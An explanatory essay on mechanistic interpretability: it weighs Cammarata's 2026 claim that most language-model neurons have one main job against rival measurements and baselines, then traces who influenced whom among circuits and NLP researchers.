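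Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. This comes close to testing the toy models' prediction that a smaller network, which has less room for its features, should mix more of them. He reports that the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If other people confirm this with blind ratings, it will be good evidence that image classifiers can run short of neurons without mixing unrelated things. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, because a clean network with a better design doesn't show why the old one was messy. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons during training. He found that they spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

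Earlier measurements of image networks were less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people example images for a unit and asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more data, were no easier to predict, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. Both these results and Cammarata's could be right, because the nine networks differed in design and training, whereas Cammarata changed only the size of a single design. But Zimmermann's results make it unlikely that better networks generally have more interpretable neurons. Batch normalization had already made AlexNet more accurate but its units less interpretable.

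Other directions can also be easier to understand than individual neurons. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compares AlexNet's most important neurons with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components captured more of what the network does, and people in a user study found them more interpretable. So even if most neurons have one meaning, they need not be the best units for explaining every network.

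### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to something related as well, and then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who noticed only that the trained neuron responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

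He describes recursive generalization as nearly the opposite of superposition. It groups things because they are related, whereas superposition groups things because they rarely occur together, which keeps interference low. "Diy" and "do it yourself" often appear in the same text, so grouping them would be a poor way to avoid interference. A simple check would be to measure how often the different things that activate a neuron occur near one another.

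Another of his examples shows how a tool can miss the connection. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes data look like random letters. Cammarata expected this neuron to finally be an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, which few human raters would have thought to do, he found words with "pr".

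A long enough chain can connect almost anything, which weakens recursive generalization as an explanation. A useful control would be to give the same judge texts that activate two different neurons and ask for a chain between them. If the judge succeeded about as often as with texts from one neuron, the chains would be very weak evidence that a neuron has one meaning. Tracking how a neuron develops during training gives better evidence, because the training process, not the researcher, determines the order of the steps.

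Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. Cammarata holds that when a neuron has two or three meanings, they belong together in how the network uses them. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects how researchers read circuits. A weight from a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself" has one interpretation if later neurons treat the two alike. If some later neurons use only the letters, the weight is ambiguous, like a weight from the old cat and car neuron.

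Training can also produce specialized neurons for a simpler reason, which is that the inputs fall into clusters, each with its own rule for making a prediction. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes networks trained on such inputs. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a substantial share of the active ones had weights that lined up with a single cluster, matching both the direction that identifies the cluster and the direction that its prediction depends on. Many of these neurons also activated mainly for that cluster, although a score above one half was enough to count as monosemantic. If text has a similar structure, neurons with one meaning would be less surprising in language models than the toy models suggest, but real text may not fall into such distinct clusters.

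### Ninety percent of what?

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

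A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in older networks with a ReLU can't have negative values, but those in Qwen3-32B can. Each of them computes two weighted sums of its input, g (the gate) and u, and has the activation

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g is 4 and u is 2, then a = SiLU(g) × u is about 7.9. If u is −2 instead, a is about −7.9. The neuron adds a times its output vector w to the residual stream, so the two signs change the stream in opposite directions and can have different effects.

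Counting poles makes sense for that reason, but it is more lenient than counting neurons. A neuron that activated positively on Colorado and negatively on invoices would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those would have two different meanings. How much this matters depends on how many neurons use both signs.

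Cammarata says himself that the percentage depends on several choices:

- how far down into weak activations the audit goes
- how deep in the network the neuron is
- whether the activation range is divided by percentiles or by fractions of the maximum
- what counts as "one thing", such as the same idiom in two languages

A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines of the period. This could count as one theme or three topics. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He notes that these samples were small and the score is only a rough guide, but he kept it because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

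How a judge searches could matter as much as the threshold. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also uses AI agents to explain neurons in language models, but it starts from the premise that polysemanticity is widespread and that a single pass fails to capture a neuron's several concepts. An agent looking for one unifying theme may well reach a different verdict on the *Titanic* neuron than one looking for separate meanings. An audit would be more convincing if both kinds of agent judged the same neurons without knowing the hypothesis.

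*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by a group using the name inneratom-ai, announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. As of 28 November 2026, the results were still to come.

### Where the 1.7% comes from

Cammarata contrasts his 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when he started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. Steven Bills and colleagues, including Cammarata, presented the project in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the researchers scored the descriptions by how well they predicted activations. Cunningham and colleagues later used this method for their dictionaries.

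The descriptions of 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7 on a mixture of strongly activating and random text. On random text alone, only 0.2% did. Using a higher threshold of 0.8, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the descriptions matched more than 1,000 neurons but failed for the vast majority.

The two percentages therefore measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether a short description could predict how strongly a neuron responds, while the new audit checks whether a pole has one main job. A neuron with a single job would fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 described that job badly, and one that responds to two unrelated things could still pass with the description "the number 5 and people's names". The two studies also used different models and tools, and counted different units. thezvi, who is broadly favourable to the essay, objects that this was not "an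 apples-to-apples jump".

A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL itself. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of its neurons and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the difference from 1.7%. Because the model is the same, the difference must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both. Rescoring the same 500 neurons with the 2023 method and new descriptions would help separate these two explanations.

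The median score of 0 out of 14 that Bricken and colleagues gave neurons is a poor comparison for similar reasons. Their rater examined equal intervals across the whole activation range, so weak responses counted heavily. Their model had only one layer, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognize.

### Would random directions pass too?

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that the top examples for a random direction, like those for a single neuron, can look coherent. If an audit uses only the examples that excite each neuron most, a high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that neurons have one meaning, unless random directions pass much less often.

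In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but sentences from a different collection of text suggested a different concept for the same neuron. Linear combinations of neurons showed the same effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to each collection covering only a small part of possible English. A neuron that responds to several things will seem to respond to only one if the collection contains only that one.

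To guard against this, an audit would use several very different collections of text and give the judge random directions mixed in with the neurons. If 90% of neuron poles and 85% of random directions had "one main job", the results would reflect the judge more than the model. But random directions could score fairly well even in a network where every neuron had exactly one meaning, so the comparison works better with tests that are harder to pass than a check for coherence.

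Some of those tests appeared on 10 November in a companion paper by Cammarata and four colleagues. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses random directions as baselines in its circuit analysis, which covers how the rest of the network activates each neuron and uses its output.

### Weak activations

Cammarata's percentage varies with how many weak activations one includes, so it matters whether the model's performance depends on them. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

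This is a good reason to focus on strong activations. But a small average increase can hide serious damage to a rare ability, as it did when Zhou and colleagues removed the "bed" unit from AlexNet. Sparse activation also doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. Superposition requires features to be sparse, and a neuron with five rare meanings could be inactive nearly all the time.

The number also depends on the model and on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the same rule kept about 18% of active neurons. When they instead ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same increase in loss.

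They then applied the limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

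In mixture-of-experts models, neurons can also look selective because of the router, which chooses the experts. If the router sent mostly chemistry to one expert, every neuron in that expert would look like a chemistry neuron. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

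### From a label to a prediction

Tigges and colleagues also tried to avoid arguing about whether two topics are similar, so they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in different contexts and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which is more careful than saying that every neuron means one thing.

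They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This result is less impressive than it sounds because random text is usually easy to rule out. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, the neuron will be active in only about one in 54 of the passages the judge picks.

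The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows they understood something about what activates a neuron most, but they could have done the same for a neuron with a second meaning.

The third test is the most informative because it measures how well a description can replace a neuron's activations in the model. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations and substituted the values that a judge predicted from the description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the repairable increase in loss. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the predicted values would lower the loss by about 0.006. A label that merely sounded right would not do this, but the result excludes weak activations, and more than a quarter of the repairable increase remained.

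### Reading what a neuron writes

A description of what activates a neuron can miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore looks at what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so it also comes from outside Goodfire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, responds both to a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to one about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". It would look polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

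Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which assigns a direction to every word in the vocabulary. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is better evidence against arbitrary mixing than a coherent set of top examples, because a neuron that stored "cat" and "car" together should push the model towards both words whenever it is active.

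This still doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron can write one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, without ever writing both at once. The J-lens also captures only concepts it can express as words in the vocabulary, so it might miss a neuron's second contribution if that contribution is to grammar, for example.

In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, then used them to steer models and detect harmful text. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, so the neurons' labels were informative enough to choose effective interventions. As detectors, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though generally better than searches for keywords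 or similar passages. Dictionaries also did worse than trained probes at this kind of task. But neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no training or labelled examples.

### Many clean neurons at once

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from talk of a major moment in scientific history to irritation. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two of the harshest. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thought the post would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. The November experiments address part of Potts's complaint but not Hilton's,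 because someone can label a neuron correctly and still not know what the network does with it.

Nanda makes a related objection in Hindustan Times. A neuron for pointed objects could be harmless by itself but contribute to a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This is the connectionists' idea of a distributed code, where each unit may have a clear meaning but the important information is in the combination. Even a complete and accurate list of what each neuron means would not reveal such a plan without an understanding of how the neurons work together.

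Cammarata expects neurons to become easier to explain as more of the network is labelled, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, which he compares to a crossword. He also thinks that a vague concept like deception is made of many smaller parts, so researchers may do better to map the whole network before looking for deception. This is plausible, but he calls it highly speculative that such a map might be most of what interpretability needs.

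The number of neurons is a more immediate difficulty. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a description that kept the model's loss within 2.9% of normal would involve about 286,000 neurons per token. A single behaviour may need far fewer, and inneratom-ai credit the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could interpret them individually, but no single neuron stored the answer.

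## Who influenced whom

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 disputes an essay that he helped to write in 2020, so its origin is clear. Other links in this history are much less certain. Citations and the researchers' own accounts only partly support telling it as one long argument, in which Szegedy and Karpathy warned that single units might mean nothing by themselves, and Olah and others then spent years looking for something better.

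From strongest to weakest, the links are of these kinds:

- Reply: a work says that it takes up an earlier claim, either to answer it or to build on it.
- Citation: a work cites the claim but doesn't depend on it.
- Shared people: somebody who knew the earlier claim well went on to do the later work.
- Separate: researchers reached a similar result without building on the earlier one.

### What *Zoom In* cites

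In their 2020 essay on circuits, Olah and colleagues cite the 2015 paper by Karpathy and colleagues among visualizations that hint at a rich inner world in neural networks, and again among studies of neurons that seem to mean something. The paper is fair evidence that single units can be interpretable, since it documents cells that track quotations and line length. But they don't cite Karpathy's blog post, where he warned that only about 5% of the cells did anything he could interpret.

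The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues is not on the essay's reference list either. The only work by Szegedy listed is the 2015 paper that introduced InceptionV1, the network the group was studying. Yet five of the 2013 paper's seven writers appear in the essay. Olah and colleagues thank Szegedy and Ilya Sutskever, quote Ian Goodfellow, and cite other work by Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus. Two of the essay's writers, Olah and Ludwig Schubert, knew about the warning, since they had compared their own results with the 2013 finding in *Feature Visualization*. They didn't present the essay as an answer to it.

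They did have more recent sceptics in mind. The works they cite for the view that it is a mistake to think neurons are meaningful all date from 2017 to 2019. Among them are Morcos and colleagues, who had found that selective units matter no more than others, and several papers arguing that image networks rely on texture or on patterns people can't see. One of those papers is about adversarial examples, which were the 2013 paper's other discovery, so that discovery did reach the essay indirectly.

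*Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020), the introduction to the series, also defends an old, optimistic idea against recent doubts. It begins with "the original narrative of deep learning", in which each neuron builds on the features of the layer before.

Among the early warnings, the evidence of influence on the essay is strongest for the work of Nguyen and colleagues, who found the turtle and scuba diver unit in 2016. Olah and colleagues cite their paper and use its word "multifaceted" for neurons that respond to several different cases. The essay's glossary describes a polysemantic neuron as a multifaceted neuron whose cases are unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues had left open whether their amalgams were real, and the new term named one possible answer.

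Much of the method came from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues call three of their tests for curve detectors (strongly activating photographs, artificial images and tuning curves) classic methods from the study of vision, and they cite 1962 work on the cat's visual cortex. They thank Brian Wandell for pushing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons. They also say all their work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev's early explorations of image networks.

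### Replies, relatives and coincidences

Bau and colleagues gave the clearest reply to the 2013 warning. In 2017, they took it as their default hypothesis and tested it by rotating a layer. Their result is the only major finding in this history that we can trace to the warning without guessing.

Shared authorship is weaker evidence of influence, because the same person can help write papers that support opposite views. Sutskever, for example, co-wrote both the 2013 paper, which placed meaning in the whole space of activations, and the 2017 sentiment neuron paper, which found almost as much information about sentiment in one unit as in all 4,096.

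The sentiment neuron resembles Karpathy's earlier quote detector, since both are single units in recurrent networks that read text one character or byte at a time. The resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier work led to the later one, because anyone who trained such a network and looked for informative units might have found one. Olah and colleagues cite both in the same list, which shows that later readers saw them as related.

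Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they wanted to do for transformer language models what the earlier circuits work had tried to do for InceptionV1, and Olah led the project. They also made the rotation argument that Szegedy and colleagues had applied to word vectors in 2013. But they derived it from the architecture of the residual stream, and anyone who writes down the equations could do the same, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

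The evidence of separate discovery is better for polysemantic neurons in language models. Elhage and colleagues had struggled to interpret MLP neurons in 2021. Black and colleagues then published evidence that typical neurons in such models are polysemantic. In a later note on the 2021 paper, Olah wrote that his group was relieved not to be the only one finding this. The two groups shared the word "polysemantic", however, so only the observation was separate.

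| Later result | Earlier claim | Evidence | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS231n's notes on ReLU neurons | Units are no better than random directions (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) | The notes credit the 2013 paper | Reply |
| Rotating a layer makes it less interpretable (Bau and colleagues, 2017) | The same claim | The 2013 claim is their default hypothesis | Reply |
| Random directions are interpretable, but less often than neurons (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) | The same claim | The paper compares its result with the 2013 finding | Citation |
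| Features are directions (Olah and colleagues, 2020) | The same claim | No citation, but Olah and Schubert had discussed it in 2017 | Shared people |
| Neurons can be meaningful (Olah and colleagues, 2020) | Some cells are interpretable (Karpathy and colleagues, 2015) | Second of 44 references | Citation |
| Polysemantic neurons (Olah and colleagues, 2020) | Some units look like amalgams (Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) | Citation, and a definition built on the word "multifaceted" | Reply |
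| Circuits in transformers (Elhage and colleagues, 2021) | Circuits in image networks (2020) | They say they are attempting something similar | Reply |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) | Superposition of cars and dogs (2020) | Olah helped write both | Shared people |
| Typical neurons in language models are polysemantic (Black and colleagues, 2022) | MLP neurons are hard to interpret (2021) | Olah's relief that another group had found it too | Separate |
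| Dictionaries for Pythia models (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) | Autoencoders can undo superposition (Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) | Lee Sharkey helped write both | Shared people |
| Most neurons have one main job (Cammarata, 2026) | The cat and car neuron is polysemantic (2020) | He disputes his own earlier reading | Reply |

The table makes the early warnings look more important than they were, because several rows repeat one claim from 2013. That claim led directly to a way of measuring units, but there is much less evidence that it led anyone to study circuits. According to the contributions note in *Zoom In*, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. He says he was worried about a different problem at the time.

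### Why "mechanistic"?

At the time, the most popular way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map. The usual version calculates how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. For a photograph of a ski resort, the map might highlight the snow and some trees. It would not show which units detect snow, or how the network combines snow with trees to classify the photograph.

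*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", reports that Olah coined it to set his work on circuits apart from methods such as saliency maps. It quotes explanations Olah gave in 2024, in which he said that many of his colleagues at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade people like this colleague to give his work a second look.

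This motive differs from answering Szegedy or Karpathy. They had warned against reading meaning into single units, whereas saliency maps can ignore units altogether. Olah was recalling events from about six years earlier, so the details may be unreliable. But his account fits the period, since several papers had recently criticized saliency methods. In 2018, for example, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these methods produce nearly the same map even after random weights replace a network's learned ones.

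The distinction did not last. Researchers who study circuits now use gradients to estimate which components matter, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the name "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to exclude this kind of method. Researchers also revived the objection to saliency maps when they compared sparse autoencoders with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues titled their paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, echoing the 2018 paper *Sanity checks for saliency maps*.

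The word itself also became vague. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability by analogy with a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways people have used it since:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that looks at a network's internals
- research by people from one particular community
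- all research on interpretability

Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. It would exclude induction heads, the field's best-known discovery, unless someone also explained how the model recognizes the repeated pattern and turns the copied information into a prediction. At the other extreme, the language researcher Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability seemed to differ from other interpretability mainly in the authors' social network.

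### A history centred on Olah

In his 2025 account of this history, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put Olah at the centre and treated moves between laboratories as the main turning points. Much of this is easy to confirm. Olah worked on image networks at Google and OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and other researchers from the circuits project also moved there. The contribution notes in the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues credit Olah with the framework's foundational ideas and with discovering induction heads.

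The same notes show that no one person accounts for the whole history. *Zoom In* credits Gabriel Goh with the first recurring pattern in circuits, the use of negative weights to make neurons more specialized, and Cammarata with tracing much larger circuits. In the 2021 paper, Nelson Elhage found evidence of neurons that clear old information from the residual stream, which helped the group see the stream as a channel between layers. Amodei is not a detached historian, because he coauthored that paper and, according to the notes, contributed heavily to its high-level framing.

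Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the history differently. They argue that mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where its goals were new, and that its researchers then moved to language models without noticing that another community had been pursuing similar goals for years. They call this a historical accident. Both come from the older language research community, so they are not neutral, but they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda before publishing it.

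### The other line, in language research

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about grammar in 2016, mostly on recurrent networks like the ones Karpathy had studied. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By 2020, the association's main conference had a track for interpretability. All of this preceded Elhage and colleagues' first paper on transformers.

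The language researchers started from word vectors as well as neurons. The "Paris" and "France" arithmetic that impressed Szegedy and colleagues had made Mikolov's vectors popular in NLP, and many people looked for meaning in the vectors' geometry. Critics soon objected that some properties of the vectors had little to do with model performance, and that the geometry depended heavily on word frequency. Saphra and Wiegreffe see the influence of vector arithmetic in steering. On this account, part of the case for directions came to language model research from word vectors rather than through work on image networks.

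The most common method was probing. Language researchers trained probes to detect properties such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network's activations, but the probe might have learned the task itself, and the network might never use the information.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is merely memorizing words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also predicts the random labels with 93% accuracy, it can evidently memorize words, so its success is little evidence of what the network has learned. Other researchers found that badly designed probes seemed to get more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Researchers evaluating sparse autoencoders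 learned much the same lesson several years later.

Language researchers also studied attention heads. In 2019, several groups found heads in BERT whose attention followed grammatical relations, and others showed that some heads had a causal role. Researchers also disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Elhage and colleagues addressed this dispute in 2021, arguing that attention patterns are easy to interpret when a head acts alone but can mislead when heads work together. In an induction head, for example, the pattern shows which token the model copies, but not that the head relies on information from an earlier head to find it. This mechanism gave a new explanation for the disagreement, and it is one of the clearest cases in which circuits researchers added to the older work.

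Between 2017 and 2020, researchers also linked single neurons in language models to sentiment, grammar, bias and particular sequences of words. Many checked their findings by intervening on the neurons. Later critics argued that a large model is more than the sum of its neurons, partly because of polysemanticity. The early warnings thus had a parallel in language research, where people kept arguing about single neurons while the circuits group worked on images.

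### Who invented activation patching?

The dispute about credit is easiest to check for activation patching, the method Wang and colleagues used to find the name circuit in GPT-2 small. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda traced the method to a paper published that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues on locating and editing facts in GPT models. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

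Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. Suppose changing a name in a prompt lowers the score of the right answer by 4. Researchers can then restore the original prompt and copy in only one attention head's activation from the changed run, which is the same operation as patching a head. If the score falls by 1, about a quarter of the effect passes through that head. The heads' shares need not add up to the whole, because heads can interact or replace one another. Geiger and colleagues intervened on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, to test whether its internal steps matched a proposed theory.

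This work is more closely linked to the circuits community than the missing credit suggests. Yonatan Belinkov, a language researcher at the Technion in Israel, coauthored both the paper by Vig and colleagues and the one by Meng and colleagues. So the method in Nanda's guide seems more likely to have been passed down without the earlier citation than to have been rediscovered.

David Bau, another coauthor of the paper by Meng and colleagues, had led the 2017 work that answered Szegedy and colleagues, and he later helped write *Sparse Feature Circuits*. His work therefore connects the 2013 warning to circuits built from dictionary features in a way that doesn't depend on Olah's moves between laboratories. The connection is through Bau himself more than through one continuous argument, since he worked on several different questions along the way.

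### Sparse codes before autoencoders

The ideas behind sparse autoencoders go back further than those behind circuits. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of natural photographs by adding up a few patterns from a learned list. Training penalized both errors in the rebuilt patch and the use of many patterns, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. The learned patterns looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the ones that excite certain cells in the visual cortex. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field's model searched for the best combination of patterns for every patch, while a sparse autoencoder computes one in a single pass through its encoder.

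Language researchers applied sparse codes to word vectors well before anyone used them to undo superposition in transformers. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers from 2018 onwards, including one in which Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a form of sparse autoencoder to make word vectors more interpretable. Their problem was easier in one respect, because each word had a single vector, whereas a transformer produces a new one every time the word occurs.

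Olah's group had some contact with this tradition. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thanked Olshausen for comments and support, and Olah had presented their ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. But when they discussed how to separate polysemantic neurons into pure features, they referred to research on disentangled representations, not sparse coding. The thanks are therefore weak evidence that dictionary learning at Anthropic originated in this contact.

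Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published their results on toy data in 2022. Olah mentioned their report in a note of February 2023 as one way to remove features from superposition, so the group at Anthropic knew of it before Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries later that year. However, the group had also been trying to solve the same problem by changing the architecture.

### "When we reinvent probing again"

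As circuits work became popular, language researchers began to complain publicly that new papers overlooked earlier research. In 2023, Belinkov called a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations important, but objected that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi pointed out that an ability others had presented as a discovery in large models resembled an example from a 2014 paper on word vectors, though he said newer models probably did it much better.

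These complaints come from social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe quote only a handful. The complaints show that the annoyance was real, but not how much of the work was repetition. Activation patching is stronger evidence of repetition because we can compare dates and methods. There are also counterexamples, such as the discovery of induction heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves say that it went beyond earlier studies of attention, which had described heads one at a time, and that it excited language researchers.

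The complaint is also unfair to some of the early circuits papers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were following earlier studies of attention heads, and pointed readers to a review of research on BERT because they couldn't do justice to all the earlier work. They said that most of their mathematical observations were not new either, and named a paper by Yihe Dong and colleagues that had already split an attention network into the same paths. The contribution they claimed was using this mathematics to reverse engineer models.

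Other replies came closer to a defence. In his 2022 guide, Nanda declined to give a strict technical definition of the field and wrote that it "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. This is probably true, but it doesn't justify omitting earlier work that used the same methods. Nanda later conceded that the community's efforts to publish at academic conferences had not reached the specialized venues for language research. He also described rewriting one of his studies for academic readers, hoping to interest more of them.

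### Who read whom

The two groups were unlikely to find each other's work by accident. When the circuits project began, machine learning research was mostly about computer vision. At ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. A researcher who moved from images to language in 2021 could therefore have read widely in machine learning and missed the ACL literature.

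Circuits researchers also published in different places. In 2020, Olah and colleagues invited readers to join an open project on Slack, and later thanked people there for detailed feedback. Anthropic put its transformer papers on its own website, with exercises and videos for learning the approach. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most of the community's work until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared that better understanding would speed up the development of dangerous AI.

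This made it easy for each side to misjudge the other. Circuits researchers could take language researchers' silence on the forums as a lack of interest, when many language researchers didn't know the forums existed. Language researchers saw newcomers who never cited them. ACL's rules on sharing papers before publication had also discouraged some people from submitting there, until the association changed the rules.

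New researchers often learned the field from the people who had built the circuits community. AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Nanda as someone who had worked with Olah at Anthropic and was now producing resources to help the field grow. Popular guides, including some of his, often listed papers from 2021 or 2022 as the first reading on language models, so a newcomer who followed one would learn about induction heads in the first week and might never hear of Vig or Geiger.

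Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside machine learning because they believed advanced AI could be an existential threat and understanding models might reduce the danger. Since 2021, the training programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has been an important way into the field for them. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have granted millions of dollars for this research. At some elite universities, student societies offered free meals where students discussed mechanistic interpretability and existential risk.

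The money and enthusiasm around mechanistic interpretability gave language researchers a reason to adopt the name for work they were already doing. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge this openly, noting that students need advisors and funders need people to fund. The name is therefore weak evidence of who influenced whom, since two papers can both use it without sharing any predecessors.

By 2023, circuits researchers and NLP researchers were meeting more often. That year, BlackboxNLP invited circuits researchers to a panel on the divide between the two groups, and Belinkov urged them to submit their papers to NLP conferences. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which Belinkov and Bau coauthored with others, combined feature dictionaries like Anthropic's with the causal methods that NLP researchers had been using since 2020.
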